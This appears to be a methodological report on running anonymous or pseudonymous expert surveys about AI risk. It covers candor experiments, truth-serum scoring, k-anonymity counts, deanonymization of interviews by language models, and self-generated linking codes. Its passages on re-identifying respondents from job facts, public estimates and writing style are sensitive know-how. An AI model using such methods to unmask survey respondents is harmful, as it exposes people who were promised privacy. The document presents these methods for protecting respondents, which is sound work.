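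Staff with unnumbered envelopes also reported more intense regret on 7 of 19 measures, but this may not reflect greater candor. The questionnaire had 105 items, of which 12 differed significantly between the groups, and chance would produce at least that many about 6% of the time. Even if the difference is real, people with the strongest regrets may have been less likely to return numbered envelopes.

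Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, tried to separate these possibilities. They sent a questionnaire on trauma and mental health to 324 male veterans of the first Gulf War era who had applied for disability benefits. They randomly assigned each man to one of three levels of privacy. The counts below of men reporting sexual abuse are calculated from the published percentages.

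| Privacy | Invited | Replied | Reported sexual abuse | Share of those who replied | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal code on the questionnaire | 109 | 61 | 9 | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| Code on the envelope, which staff separated on arrival | 109 | 69 | 23 | 33.3% | 21.1% |
| No code, with a separate postcard to confirm the reply | 106 | 66 | 9 | 13.6% | 8.5% |

The middle condition yielded more than twice as many reports as full anonymity, whereas the figures would rise from the top row to the bottom if privacy simply made people more honest. Response rates were 56.0%, 63.3% and 62.3%, too similar to explain much, but the kinds of men who replied seem to have differed between groups. In the envelope group, 65% of respondents had used the veterans' mental health services in the past year, compared with 33% in the postcard group. Part of that difference arose by chance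 in the random assignment, since 54% of the men invited in the envelope group and 38% in the postcard group had used those services.

With fewer than 70 replies per group and many comparisons, the pattern may be partly noise. It also fits poorly with earlier research, cited in *The Airman's Edge Project*, which found that military personnel underreport suicidal thoughts when their answers are identifiable. Still, Murdoch and colleagues' account of why a more private survey can get more admissions applies to every study of this kind. The same people may answer more honestly, people who would otherwise have stayed away may take part, or too many of those people may take part, which makes the estimate worse.

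Payment had a clearer effect on response rates than privacy did. Of the veterans offered $20, 68.1% replied, compared with 52.8% of those offered $10. An organizer who only wants more replies should probably raise the fee before changing the privacy protections, but a higher fee doesn't give frightened respondents a reason to tell the truth.

### Economic forecasters and central bankers

Experts who make forecasts in their own field put their reputations at stake, even though they aren't confessing to anything. Economists have the longest record of such forecasts. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter, publishes each person's forecasts under a number instead of a name. The survey is therefore pseudonymous, and the bank holds the key that links numbers to names.

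Other surveys print names, which allows a comparison. In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002), Owen Lamont studied forecasts that economists gave to *Business Week* under their own names. As forecasters became older and better established, their predictions strayed further from the consensus and became less accurate. He took this as a sign that they were managing their reputations. In 1997, after an early version of Lamont's paper had appeared, Tom Stark, an economist at the Philadelphia bank, repeated the test on forecasts his bank published without names and got contradictory results. The results could differ because only one of the surveys printed names.

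In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) studied the Blue Chip survey, which also names its forecasters. They found that the forecasters who strayed furthest from the consensus tended to work in industries where publicity is worth most. This suggests that putting names on AI risk estimates could make some people bolder, not only more cautious.

This evidence is weaker than an experiment's, because different people answered the surveys and nobody assigned them at random. Ottaviani and Sørensen also raise the practical problem that forecasters often seem to send anonymous surveys numbers they have already prepared for publication. Changing the numbers takes effort, and the survey's editor might notice. AI researchers who have already posted a risk estimate online will probably repeat it.

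The Federal Reserve provides something closer to an experiment. Its interest-rate committee had taped its meetings for years, and members generally believed that staff erased the tapes after writing the minutes. In late 1993 they learned that transcripts existed, and the Fed agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Members' votes had always been public, so the change mainly exposed what they said in discussion.

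Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) were less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's interest-rate proposals once they knew that the public would eventually read their words. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software that sorts speech into topics to compare newer members, who have more of a reputation to build, with experienced ones. After the change, newer members came better prepared and talked more about economic data, but they conformed more when the committee turned to policy. By a measure of how far each member influenced later discussion, the better preparation outweighed the conformity.

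The committee members showed both effects seen in the student experiments, though they had far more expertise and far more to lose. The net benefit that Hansen and colleagues found doesn't fully carry over to surveys. A committee can use a well-researched argument even if the speaker holds back her real opinion, but the purpose of a survey of beliefs is to collect that opinion. If the prospect of exposure five years later changed how central bankers spoke, a panel's plan to release individual answers "eventually" may already be affecting those answers.

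*ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting consensus studies, describes the same trade-off in expert panels, where anonymity frees members from pressure to conform but leaves nobody accountable for an individual vote. It recommends that researchers state who was anonymous to whom, and how.

### Paying people to tell the truth

If anonymity makes people careless, rewarding honesty might make them careful again. Proper scoring rules, such as LEAP's Brier score, can do this only when the outcome can later be checked, so they don't help with forecasts of extinction.

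The psychologist and economist Dražen Prelec proposed a way around this in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the others will choose each option. The main part of her score depends on whether her answer turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share giving her answer ÷ average predicted share)

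Here "average" means the geometric mean. A further part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose the question is whether the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is at least 10%. Before considering her own opinion, Ruth thinks it equally likely that 60% or 20% of experts privately believe the answer is yes. She believes it is yes, which is some evidence that this belief is common, so she now gives the 60% case a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. She therefore expects 50% of the panel to say yes. A colleague who starts with the same assumptions but believes the answer is no expects only 33% to say yes.

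The panel's average prediction combines predictions from people like Ruth and people like her colleague, so it will tend to be lower than the share of yes answers Ruth expects. If everyone else is honest, her expected score is 0.11 for saying yes and −0.19 for saying no. For her colleague, the expected scores are 0.05 for no and −0.28 for yes. Each of them has the highest expected score when telling the truth, and their answers can be scored without waiting until 2100.

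John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) tested an incentive for truthful answers on over 2,000 psychologists in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*. Everyone answered anonymously, and the researchers promised a donation to a charity of each respondent's choice. They told a randomly chosen group that truthful answers would increase the donation. In that group, 35% admitted reporting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it, compared with 27% of the other respondents. The incentive group also had higher admission rates for stopping data collection early because the result looked right (23% versus 16%) and for falsifying data (1.7% versus 0.6%). The increase tended to be larger for practices that respondents considered harder to defend.

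This is the best evidence that anonymity alone doesn't make professionals fully candid about their work. The donation was also a clever choice, because it let the researchers reward an answer without knowing who gave it. But few of the psychologists can have checked Prelec's mathematics. They may simply have responded to being told that an algorithm could recognize honest answers, in which case a stern warning would have worked as well as the formula.

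An AI risk panel would run into more problems:

- Prelec's proof assumes a very large group. In a small one, Ruth's own answer noticeably changes the share that determines her score. The appendix of *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the method to language models, shows that this effect shrinks in proportion to the number of answers. With 27 lab employees, each answer shifts the share by almost 4 points.
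- The original method needs multiple-choice questions. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) used it for a multiple-choice question, but gave a bonus for well-argued reasons where people had to supply a numerical risk score. An organizer could offer ranges such as "1% to 5%", at the cost of some detail. There are also variants for small groups and for continuous answers, several of which *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) cites.
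- Honesty is the best policy only if Ruth expects the others to be honest. If she thinks that everyone at her company will say no, the argument fails.
- The reward has to compete with the fear. A slightly larger donation won't persuade someone who thinks that her job depends on the answer.

LEAP is considering other methods of this kind. Murphy and colleagues name reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say, and choice matching, which scores each respondent partly on how well the people who gave the same answer predicted everyone else's answers. No question in the first three waves used them.

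Rewarding predictions of other people's answers can also change what the survey measures. LEAP asked what percentage of panelists will say in 2030 that AI progress has been "rapid", and the average expert predicted 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then reworded it after a critic objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. The mistake would be worse for a sensitive question. If Ruth expects her colleagues to understate their risk estimates, she earns the most by including that understatement in her prediction.

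### A candor experiment for an AI risk panel

None of these studies can settle how AI experts would behave, but an experiment could. The obvious version would randomly give half of an existing panel an anonymous survey and the other half the usual confidential one. Unfortunately, existing panelists are people who have already agreed to answer without anonymity, and anyone too frightened to join isn't among them. It would be better to invite experts who have never taken part, and to assign them at random to three groups:

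- The confidential group receives an invitation promising confidentiality, and gets exactly that.
- The upgraded group receives the same invitation. After agreeing to take part, but before seeing any question, its members learn that their survey is in fact anonymous.
- The anonymous group receives an invitation that promises anonymity from the start.

People in the confidential and upgraded groups decided whether to take part after receiving the same promise, so if their answers differ, anonymity has changed the answers. People in the upgraded and anonymous groups all answer anonymously, so a difference between them comes from who accepted the invitation. If the average estimates in the confidential, upgraded and anonymous groups are 10%, 13% and 15%, the total effect of anonymity is 5 percentage points, with 3 from changed answers and 2 from changed participation. Karlan and Zinman (2009)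 used the same idea in a South African lending experiment, in which some borrowers learned only after accepting a loan that their interest rate would be lower than advertised. The surprise must always be an improvement, because inviting people to an anonymous survey and then recording their names would be indefensible.

The organizers still need to know whether an anonymous answer came from a lab employee or an economist. They could send each broad group of invitees its own link, shared by several dozen people, and compare response rates and answers by group. Murdoch and colleagues did much the same on paper. They printed a code on each questionnaire that recorded a few facts about the veteran, such as whether he was over 50 and had served in the Army. Thousands of other men had the same code, but it let the researchers compare respondents with nonrespondents even in the anonymous condition.

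They also disguised the code as part of the return address. An AI panel shouldn't copy this. If one security-minded respondent found a hidden code in a supposedly anonymous survey, word would spread quickly through the field. The invitation should say which group shares the link, for example all invitees at AI companies. Respondents can claim their fee on a separate page that has no connection to their answers, and organizers can use the claims to see who no longer needs a reminder.

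The main outcome would be the estimated chance of catastrophe by 2100. The survey should also include a question nobody has reason to fear answering, such as AI's share of electricity use in 2030, because a change there can't be due to candor about risk. To measure how carefully people answer, the organizers can record how long they spend, how often they give round numbers, and whether their answers are consistent. For instance, nobody should put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 above the chance by 2100. Skipped questions and refusals also count as outcomes.

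Finally, respondents should say how likely they think it is that their employer could find out their answers. Without this question, a null result would be hard to interpret, because respondents may not have believed the promise of anonymity.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe estimates change, while electricity forecasts and care stay the same | Less fear |
| Both kinds of answer become rounder, quicker and less consistent | Less care |
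| The confidential and upgraded groups agree, but the anonymous group differs | Different people took part |
| Nothing changes, and respondents trust the anonymous version no more than the confidential one | The experiment never reduced their fear |

The organizers should write down in advance which way they expect anonymity to shift each type of expert's answers. Opposite shifts could cancel out in the overall average, so they have to compare answers within each type, which requires far more lab staff than LEAP has among its respondents.

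Even a clear result would show only that answers depend on privacy, not that the anonymous ones are correct. A fully anonymous survey also can't link Ruth's answers from year to year. If anonymity does change answers, the next experiment should compare it with a pseudonymous version, in which each expert answers under a code and an outside body holds the key linking codes to names. Ruth would still have a reason to be careful, because she would have a track record to protect under her code.

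## Counting how many respondents could be recognized

Even if an outside body holds the key, a snooper may recognize Ruth from the job facts filed next to her code. Latanya Sweeney showed that three facts, ZIP code, birth date and gender, were together enough to single out 87% of the US population (recounted in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). Because the AI safety field is about 100,000 times smaller, much vaguer facts are enough to single someone out.

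Before sending invitations, organizers can estimate how many people could be recognized from their answers. The number depends mostly on how much detail the survey asks for about people's jobs.

### Groups that share the same facts

The usual standard is k-anonymity, which requires every record to share its indirect identifiers with at least k − 1 others. If k is 5, a snooper who knows Ruth's type of employer, role and experience will find at least five records that fit. If exactly five fit, a random guess at hers has a one in five chance of being right. The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) gives the general risk as one divided by the size of the group. A colleague who is on the panel and belongs to the same group has better odds, because she can rule out her own record, which leaves four.

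Organizers have to check combinations of questions, because each question can look safe by itself. In an example adapted from *Statistical anonymity* (Bravo-Hermsdorff, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2022), a survey panel has 50 technical researchers at companies, 50 policy staff at nonprofits, and one policy adviser at a company. Sorting people by either employer or role gives groups of 51 and 50, but sorting by both puts the adviser in a group of one.

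The main weakness of k-anonymity is that it hides which record is Ruth's but not necessarily her answer. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of a dataset in which all ten men of the same age and ethnicity in one ZIP code have cancer. Anyone who knows one of these men learns his diagnosis without finding his record. Similarly, if all five people in Ruth's group put the risk at 20% or more, her employer learns that she did too.

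Everyone in a small group would fairly often answer on the same side of the median. Suppose 339 experts, the size of LEAP's panel, fall into 67 groups of about five, and half of all answers are above the median. The chance that all five members of a group answer on the same side is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%, so we would expect about four such groups. Colleagues who discuss AI risk with each other probably agree more than this calculation assumes, which would raise the number.

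One remedy, l-diversity, requires each group to contain at least l different answers. It works poorly for numbers. If the answers in Ruth's group are 20, 22, 25, 30 and 40%, all five differ, but her employer still learns that hers is at least 20%. A stricter rule, t-closeness, requires the spread of answers within each group to resemble the spread in the whole file. That would protect Ruth, but if the groups separate lab staff from academics, it would also hide any disagreement between them, which is one of the more interesting things a panel could find.

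Mulder (2014), in *Ensuring anonymity in survey panel research*, considers identical answers less of a problem for survey panels, because people who agree on one sensitive question will usually differ on another. But those differences don't protect respondents if the snooper cares about only one question. An employer who wants to know which staff think its product could kill everyone could still find out, even if those staff disagree about electricity use.

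### Unique in the panel and unique in the field

Ruth may be the only panelist with her combination of employer, role and experience, even though several others in the field share it. A snooper who doesn't know whether she took part then can't be sure that the record is hers.

To estimate how many people are unique in the field, sort everyone into cells, one for each possible combination of facts. If a cell holds a share p of the field, each person independently has a chance p of landing in it. Ruth is alone in her cell if all N − 1 other people land elsewhere, which has probability (1 − p)^(N − 1). Averaging over everyone gives

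expected share unique = Σ p(1 − p)^(N − 1)

where the sum runs over all cells. This is a special case of what Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues call statistical exposure, the chance that a random person shares her facts with fewer than k − 1 others. Setting k to 2 gives the formula above.

Suppose a field has 3,000 people, in line with the rough estimate of a few thousand. A survey that asks for one of forty employers, ten tenure bands and four roles divides them into 40 × 10 × 4 = 1,600 cells. If all cells are equally likely, the formula reduces to (1 − 1/1,600)^2,999, or about 15%, so these three routine questions would single out around 460 people. Also asking which of three regions they live in triples the number of cells and raises the share to about 54%.

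The last column below applies the same formula to a panel of 339 people drawn entirely from this field.

| Facts recorded | Cells | Unique in the field of 3,000 | Unique in the panel of 339 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 employer types, 3 tenure bands, 4 roles | 60 | Almost none | 0.3% |
| 40 employers, 4 roles | 160 | Almost none | 12% |
| 40 employers, 10 tenure bands, 4 roles | 1,600 | 15% | 81% |
| The same, with 3 regions | 4,800 | 54% | 93% |

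Counting only unique people also understates exposure. With 1,600 cells, 88% of the field would share their combination of facts with fewer than four others, so they would fail a standard of k = 5.

The unique share depends heavily on the size of the field, which nobody knows precisely. With 1,600 cells, the share would be 39% in a field of 1,500 and 2% in a field of 6,000. An organizer who isn't sure of the field's size should use the smaller estimate, since a mistake would harm the respondents.

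Whether the panel column or the field column applies depends on what the snooper knows about who took part. Suppose Ruth is the only panelist in her cell. *Evaluation of per-record identification risk and swappability of records* gives the chance that nobody else in the field shares it as (1 − p)^(N − n), where n is the size of the panel. With 1,600 cells, that chance is 19%. On average, 1.66 people outside the panel would share her cell, so a snooper who picks a member of the field at random and finds exactly one matching record has the right person about 1/2.66 = 38% of the time.

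National panels are much safer in this respect. Mulder studied data on 10,997 current and former members of the LISS panel, a random sample of Dutch households. For the most revealing combination of facts, such a match had an estimated 0.2% or so chance of being correct. Nearly everyone in the Netherlands is outside the panel, so a match is almost always a coincidence.

If the snooper knows that Ruth took part, people outside the panel no longer help hide her. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) makes this point against researchers who find it reassuring that a person is unique only in the sample. For a snooper who knows she took part, the relevant figure is 81% rather than 15%.

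Mulder lists three ways a snooper could learn who took part. The file might cover most of the population, payment records might show it, or panelists might mention it themselves. Mulder thinks the first two are unlikely for ordinary survey panels, but all three are quite plausible in a small expert field. A panel might include half the staff of a small institute. Ruth may have to declare a $2,000 fee to her employer as outside income. LEAP asked invitees to suggest other experts, so some people know whom they suggested. Studies that thank their participants by name make the list public. It is safer to assume that a determined snooper knows who is on the panel.

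### Staff of small organizations

Real employers differ greatly in size. Suppose the same 3,000 people work for five large, ten medium and 25 small employers, and each employer's staff are spread evenly over the 40 combinations of tenure and role.

| Employers | Safety staff at each | Total staff | Share unique | Unique people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 large | 300 | 1,500 | 0.05% | 1 |
| 10 medium | 90 | 900 | 11% | 95 |
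| 25 small | 24 | 600 | 55% | 329 |

The overall share is 14%, almost the same as with equal cells. The small employers have a fifth of the staff but more than three-quarters of the unique people, which an organizer who looked only at the overall share would miss.

At a nonprofit with three safety researchers, employer and role can be enough to identify a respondent. If the four roles are equally common, each of Ruth's two colleagues has a 3/4 chance of holding a different role from hers, so the chance that she is the only one in her role is (3/4)² = 56%. Staff at such nonprofits often depend on one or two funders, who are likely to know them all by name.

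Recording the type of employer instead of its name doesn't always hide the employer, because some types, such as "Government AI safety institute, UK", contain only one. Senior people at large companies can be similarly easy to recognize, since a company may have hundreds of researchers but only one head of alignment.

The even spread within employers is also a simplification. For instance, most small policy institutes employ few engineers. Correlated facts like these narrow down who a respondent could be less than independent facts do, so the table probably overstates the exposure of a typical employee and understates that of an unusual one, such as the only engineer at a policy institute.

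### Estimates as identifiers

A risk estimate can help identify a respondent who has stated it in public, although surveys usually treat job facts as the identifying details and the estimate as the information to protect. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several public estimates. Geoffrey Hinton puts the odds of extinction from AI at between 10% and 20%, Elon Musk has gone up to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

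Suppose Ruth has said 25% on a podcast, and the file shows twelve safety researchers at AI companies. If one expert in ten gives 25%, the chance that none of the other eleven did is 0.9¹¹, or 31%. If she said 17%, which perhaps one expert in 200 would give, the chance rises to 0.995¹¹, or 95%, so an unusual answer is nearly enough to identify her.

A snooper who identifies an expert by a number she has already published also gets the rest of her row, which she has not agreed to make public. That could include her opinion of her employer's safety practices, her views on regulation, the questions she skipped, and, through her pseudonym, her answers in every other wave.

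A public estimate can help identify a respondent even if it doesn't exactly match a survey answer. Evan Hubinger has publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Anyone who believes that should also put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 above 10%. If the panel's median on that question were 10%, a snooper looking for him could discard half the responses.

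Recognizing people this way only works if they give surveys the same number they give in public. A person whose private answer is different will be harder to find, and a snooper may mistake somebody else's row for hers. That could be worse, because she then gets the blame for answers she never gave.

There is also more interest in these numbers than there used to be. Mulder splits the risk of identification into two factors:

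P(identification) = P(attempt) × P(success if attempted)

The calculations above concern only the second factor. The first is whether anyone would try to identify respondents. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, and that many people read Hubinger's reply as a communications gaffe or as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. After that much attention, a journalist, an investor or a company's communications team could have a reason to want a panel's individual answers. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely this is, but an organizer who assumed in 2023 that nobody would try should probably reconsider.

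### What each new wave adds

Repeating a survey reveals more about respondents than asking the same questions once, because the data show when answers change. The LISS panel released its members' ages but not their months of birth. However, it collected background information every month, so anyone with the data could infer a member's approximate month of birth from when their recorded age went up. Mulder found that 269 of the 10,997 members (2.4%) had a unique combination of year of birth, gender and occupation. Adding the inferred month of birth raised this to 1,559 (14.2%).

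An expert panel could easily make the same mistake with tenure. If Ruth's record moves from "5 to 9 years" to "10 years or more" in the March wave, she probably started her career in March ten years earlier. Her public professional profile very likely shows the same month. Recording the tenure band only once, at enrollment, would prevent this with almost no effect on the analysis.

Job changes make respondents even easier to recognize. If one panelist in ten changes employer each year, a panel of 339 has about three moves in a typical month, and probably no more than one of them is from an AI company to a nonprofit. People tend to announce such moves online, and some resignations are reported in the news.

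A sequence of estimates can also identify a panelist. Suppose panelists choose among ten round numbers, all equally common in the first wave. In each later wave, 70% repeat their last answer, 15% move up one step and 15% move down one step. The more often Ruth changes her answer over four waves, the fewer other panelists are likely to share her exact sequence.

| Changes in Ruth's answer | Others expected to share her sequence | Chance that nobody does |
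|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | Under 0.1% |
| One | 2.5 | 8% |
| Two | 0.5 | 59% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold generally. The respondents who update most often are the most interesting in a panel and the easiest to recognize. A snooper would need to know the sequence of a respondent's estimates, and few people publish one every few months. But experts do tell each other that they have gone from 10% to 20% and why, and a colleague who remembers two such conversations may be able to identify the respondent.

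### Written comments and language models

Organizers can group tenure into wider bands to make respondents harder to identify, but they have no equivalent method for a paragraph of text. Until recently, a skilled person needed hours to match an unsigned paragraph to its author, which protected most respondents in practice. Three studies from 2026 suggest that language models have removed much of that protection.

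Two of them used the 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025, in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. Anthropic had redacted some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which mentioned at least one publication. Li linked six of those 24 to a specific publication, which is 25% of them and 5% of all 125. Some of the six publications were theses or dissertations, which have a single author. The others narrowed the interviewee down to a group of coauthors. Li checked the matches by hand and considered them very likely correct, but had no list of true identities to confirm them.

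Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the same scientists, all of whom had discussed their past research. The model named 11 people and refused or abstained in the other 22 cases. In two of the 11, the interview contradicted what was known about the person named. That leaves nine apparent identifications, or 27% of the 33 and 7% of the 125. The researchers say they can't fully verify these either. Even if all nine are right, the sample of 11 is so small that the true success rate for named people could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. The two studies' totals can't simply be added, because both drew on the same interviews.

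Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, dealt with the missing identities by generating 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people. At least one of the models they tested identified the subjects of 506 interviews (62%). They then took a sample of 143 from those 506 and used standard software to mask the names of people, places and organizations. At least one model could still identify the subjects of 122 (85.3%).

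That figure is not the share of all respondents that a model could identify. If it held for all 506, a model could identify about 432 people, or 53% of the 822. The true share may be lower, because the sample seems to contain unusually easy cases. The best models identified 97% of the sample before masking, but at most about 78% of the 506. However, one model alone reached 85.3% after masking, so the share that at least one model could identify could be higher than reported. All 822 had also introduced themselves on a public question-and-answer forum, which makes them easier to find than most. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 real interviews, they found 43 likely matches, or 3.4%.

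Most people in the real data were not recognized, but AI researchers may be easier to recognize than most. Wen and Li found that models, on average, named the right person with high confidence for 51% of professors and 6% of actors. They attribute the higher rate for professors to their publications and affiliations, which are easy to look up. Many AI safety researchers have similar public records, and they also publish arguments about the question the survey asks.

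The artificial interviews contain about 800 words from each subject, much of it about their work. A LEAP rationale averages 92 words and is about AI, so a single one may contain nothing personal. But a panelist who explained five forecasts a month would write about 5,500 words a year. If those comments all carried the same pseudonym, a snooper would have nearly seven times as much text as one of the interviews provides. None of the three studies tested comments from an expert survey, so the actual risk could be well above or below their figures.

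Leaving the pseudonym off published comments would help, but perhaps less than hoped. Lermen and colleagues also tested whether models could match pieces of writing by the same person, such as a Reddit user's earlier and later posts. In their best test, the models found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they made were correct.

The cost is unlikely to deter anyone from trying to identify respondents. Li spent less than $0.50 per interview, and Lermen and colleagues spent between $1 and $4 per profile. At $4 each, trying all 339 members of a panel might cost about $1,400. Organizers also can't rely on AI companies to prevent such attempts, because two of the five most accurate configurations that Wen and Li tested used models whose weights anyone can download.

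Editing makes respondents harder to recognize, but it also removes information. Across the twelve model configurations that Wen and Li compared on their sample, average accuracy fell from 75% to 62% when they masked names, and to 46% when they also paraphrased the text. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34%, but nobody should do that to an expert's reasoning. A safer option is to publish a summary of the arguments that several respondents made, without quoting any of them.

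The wording of the promise also matters. When Li reported the findings, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the interviewer had told participants in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. A respondent could reasonably have taken that to mean that nobody could work out who said it. Organizers who plan to publish comments should say in the invitation that software might recognize the author.

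### A check before launch

An organizer can do most of this work with a spreadsheet, starting with a list of the people who might try to identify a respondent and what each of them already knows.

| Snooper | What they probably know | What to coarsen or drop |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Her job history, her internal messages, any fee she declared | Employer name, exact tenure, verbatim comments |
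| Colleague on the panel | What she has said in conversation, and their own answers | Exact estimates, long sequences of answers |
| Journalist | Public estimates, professional profiles, news of resignations | Exact estimates, dates of job changes |
| Funder | Which small organizations it supports, and who works there | Names of small employers, narrow specialties |
| Survey staff | The invitation list and payment records | Any job question that no planned analysis needs |

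The last row is about what the survey collects, while the others are mostly about what it releases. Organizers can record an exact estimate and publish only a range, which protects Ruth from readers but not from a leak or a court order. If they never ask for her employer's name, it can't leak from their records. Some exposure will remain whatever they ask about jobs, because published group averages can reveal individual answers, and a close colleague might guess a code that Ruth based on facts about her life.

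Next, the organizers can count the people in each cell using the invitation list, which usually has everyone's employer and role. This is better than the formula because it uses the real, uneven cell sizes. They should do this for the whole list, then draw a few hundred random panels of the expected size and see how many people end up in cells smaller than five. They should also check which employers those people work for.

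The average group has to be much larger than the minimum. If 339 panelists are spread at random over 60 equally likely cells, the average cell has between five and six people, but about 18% of panelists would be in cells of fewer than five and so fall short of k = 5. Without the question about roles, there would be 15 cells of about 23 people, and almost nobody would be in a cell that small. Each question therefore needs a planned analysis to justify it. If nobody plans to compare regions, asking about them raises the share of the field with a unique combination of answers from 15% to 54% for no benefit.

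Finally, the organizers can make a mock file that combines invented answers with the real job details of people on the invitation list, and ask two or three trusted people who know the field well to try to identify the person in each row. They may recognize someone whom the cell counts missed, such as the only economist at an AI company. A few people will remain recognizable however broad the categories are. The organizers should tell them this before they answer, and let them leave any question about their job blank.

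## Linking waves with codes that respondents make themselves

Broad job categories make Ruth harder to recognize, but several panelists share hers, so job facts alone can't link her responses across waves. She needs a pseudonym that she can produce again a year later. A self-generated code is a pseudonym that she rebuilds in every wave from a few facts about her life, so nobody has to keep a list of names and codes, and she doesn't have to remember a password.

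### Building a code

Suppose the survey asks respondents for the month of their mother's birthday, the first letter of her first name, their number of older siblings, and the first letter of their birthplace. Ruth's mother, Helen, was born in March. Ruth has one older sibling and was born in Leeds, so her code is 03-H-1-L. Next year she answers the same four questions, and the researchers look for 03-H-1-L in the old file.

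These codes link waves only if the respondent gives the same four answers each time. *Design and Application of Self-Generated Identification Codes (SGICs) for Matching Longitudinal Data* (Direnga, Timmermann and colleagues, 2016) lists what makes a good element of a code. It must apply to everyone, never change, and be something the respondent knows and the researcher doesn't. It should also vary a lot between people and have only one possible answer.

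Respondents don't always answer code questions the same way each time. In *Methods for linking COMPASS student-level data over time* (Bredin and Leatherdale, 2013), 204 Ontario students answered the same five code questions twice, a week apart. Only 1% changed their answer for the first letter of their birth month, but 7% changed it for their number of older brothers and 18% for "the last letter of your full first name". Few of these facts could have changed in a week. The students had misread the name question, and the researchers thought hyphenated names were part of the problem.

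Questions about appearance also make unreliable code elements. In a German school panel, Lipp, Stadtmüller and colleagues matched 51% of cases with a six-element code and 67% after dropping two elements, eye color and the name of the child's first teacher (*Using Record Linkage to improve matching rates of subject-generated ID-codes*, 2021). First events make better elements than favorites, because a favorite can change. Agley, Tidd and colleagues took this idea from research on password recovery and asked students for their first pet's name (*Developing and Validating a Novel Anonymous Method for Matching Longitudinal School-Based Data*, 2020). The most common answer, Max, appeared only 19 times in 1,571 questionnaires.

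For an expert panel, each element of the code also has to be hard for colleagues to find out. The right-hand column below is based mostly on common sense, because the published studies address the risk of identification by teachers and parents rather than by rival researchers.

| Element | Why the answer might vary | How a colleague could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Mother's birth month | Some people have to guess | With difficulty, unless they know the family |
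| First letter of mother's first name | Nicknames, names from another script | Social media, obituaries, a thesis dedication |
| Number of older siblings | Half-siblings and stepsiblings | Conversation |
| First letter of birthplace | Town of the hospital or of the family home, renamed cities | Biographies, interviews |
| Own middle initial | Having none, or several | The respondent's papers |
| First pet's name | Which pet counts, spelling | Conversation |

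Copying a code from another field can make respondents easier to identify. *An investigation of psychological responses to COVID-19 in Irish healthcare workers* describes a code that includes the respondent's middle initial. A hospital porter's middle initial is fairly private, but many AI researchers include theirs in the name they publish under.

### How often codes match

The best-known test, and one of the oldest, appears in *Self-generated identification codes for anonymous collection of longitudinal questionnaire data* (Kearney, Hopkins and colleagues, 1984). It linked 92% of American school students after a month and 78% after a year, counting two codes as a match if they differed in no more than one of seven elements. Direnga and colleagues report that the rates were 67% and 46% without that allowance. Fewer than 2% of the links were wrong.

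Choi, Andres and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Using self-generated identification codes to match anonymous longitudinal data*, which followed 1,064 secondary school students in Hong Kong over a one-year interval. They matched 49% perfectly and 24% partially, and left 27% unmatched.

Some unmatched people in studies like these never filled in the second questionnaire, so no code could have linked them. Direnga and colleagues matched 76% of engineering students' second tests to a first test taken about three months earlier, compared with 72% previously matched using official student numbers. They could check the handwritten forms by comparing the handwriting. The codes had linked 220 tests and missed 17 that the handwriting showed could be linked, so the codes found about 93% of the pairs that existed.

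McGloin, Holcomb and Main (1996), in *Matching Anonymous Pre-Posttests Using Subject-Generated Information*, used a stricter check and got a less favorable result. They gave 745 students a second anonymous identifier on a sticker to show which questionnaires came from the same person. The codes correctly matched 75.2% of the pairs, left 22.1% unmatched and matched 2.7% to the wrong person. *CANDIDATE*, which presents a rival way of generating codes, cites this result and suggests that linking three people in four may be too unreliable.

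The longest record comes from a Duisburg panel that began in 2002 and asked participants about crimes they had committed, in 13 waves from age 13 to age 30. *Challenges in Assigning Panel Data With Cryptographic Self-generated Codes* (Beckord, 2024) reports that the first year's five-element code produced 324 duplicates among 3,411 pupils, and that adding a sixth element reduced this to 32. In 2008 the team linked 87% of questionnaires to the previous year's, but this took a great deal of manual work because staff compared the handwriting on every candidate pair.

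| Elements that differed | Pairs checked | Pairs judged to be one person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,987 | 93% |
| One | 786 | 80% |
| Two | 1,328 | 15% |
| Three | 306 | 9% |

An online survey has no handwriting to compare. If its codes performed like those in Duisburg, a fifth of the one-difference pairs its organizers accepted would be wrong, and they couldn't tell which.

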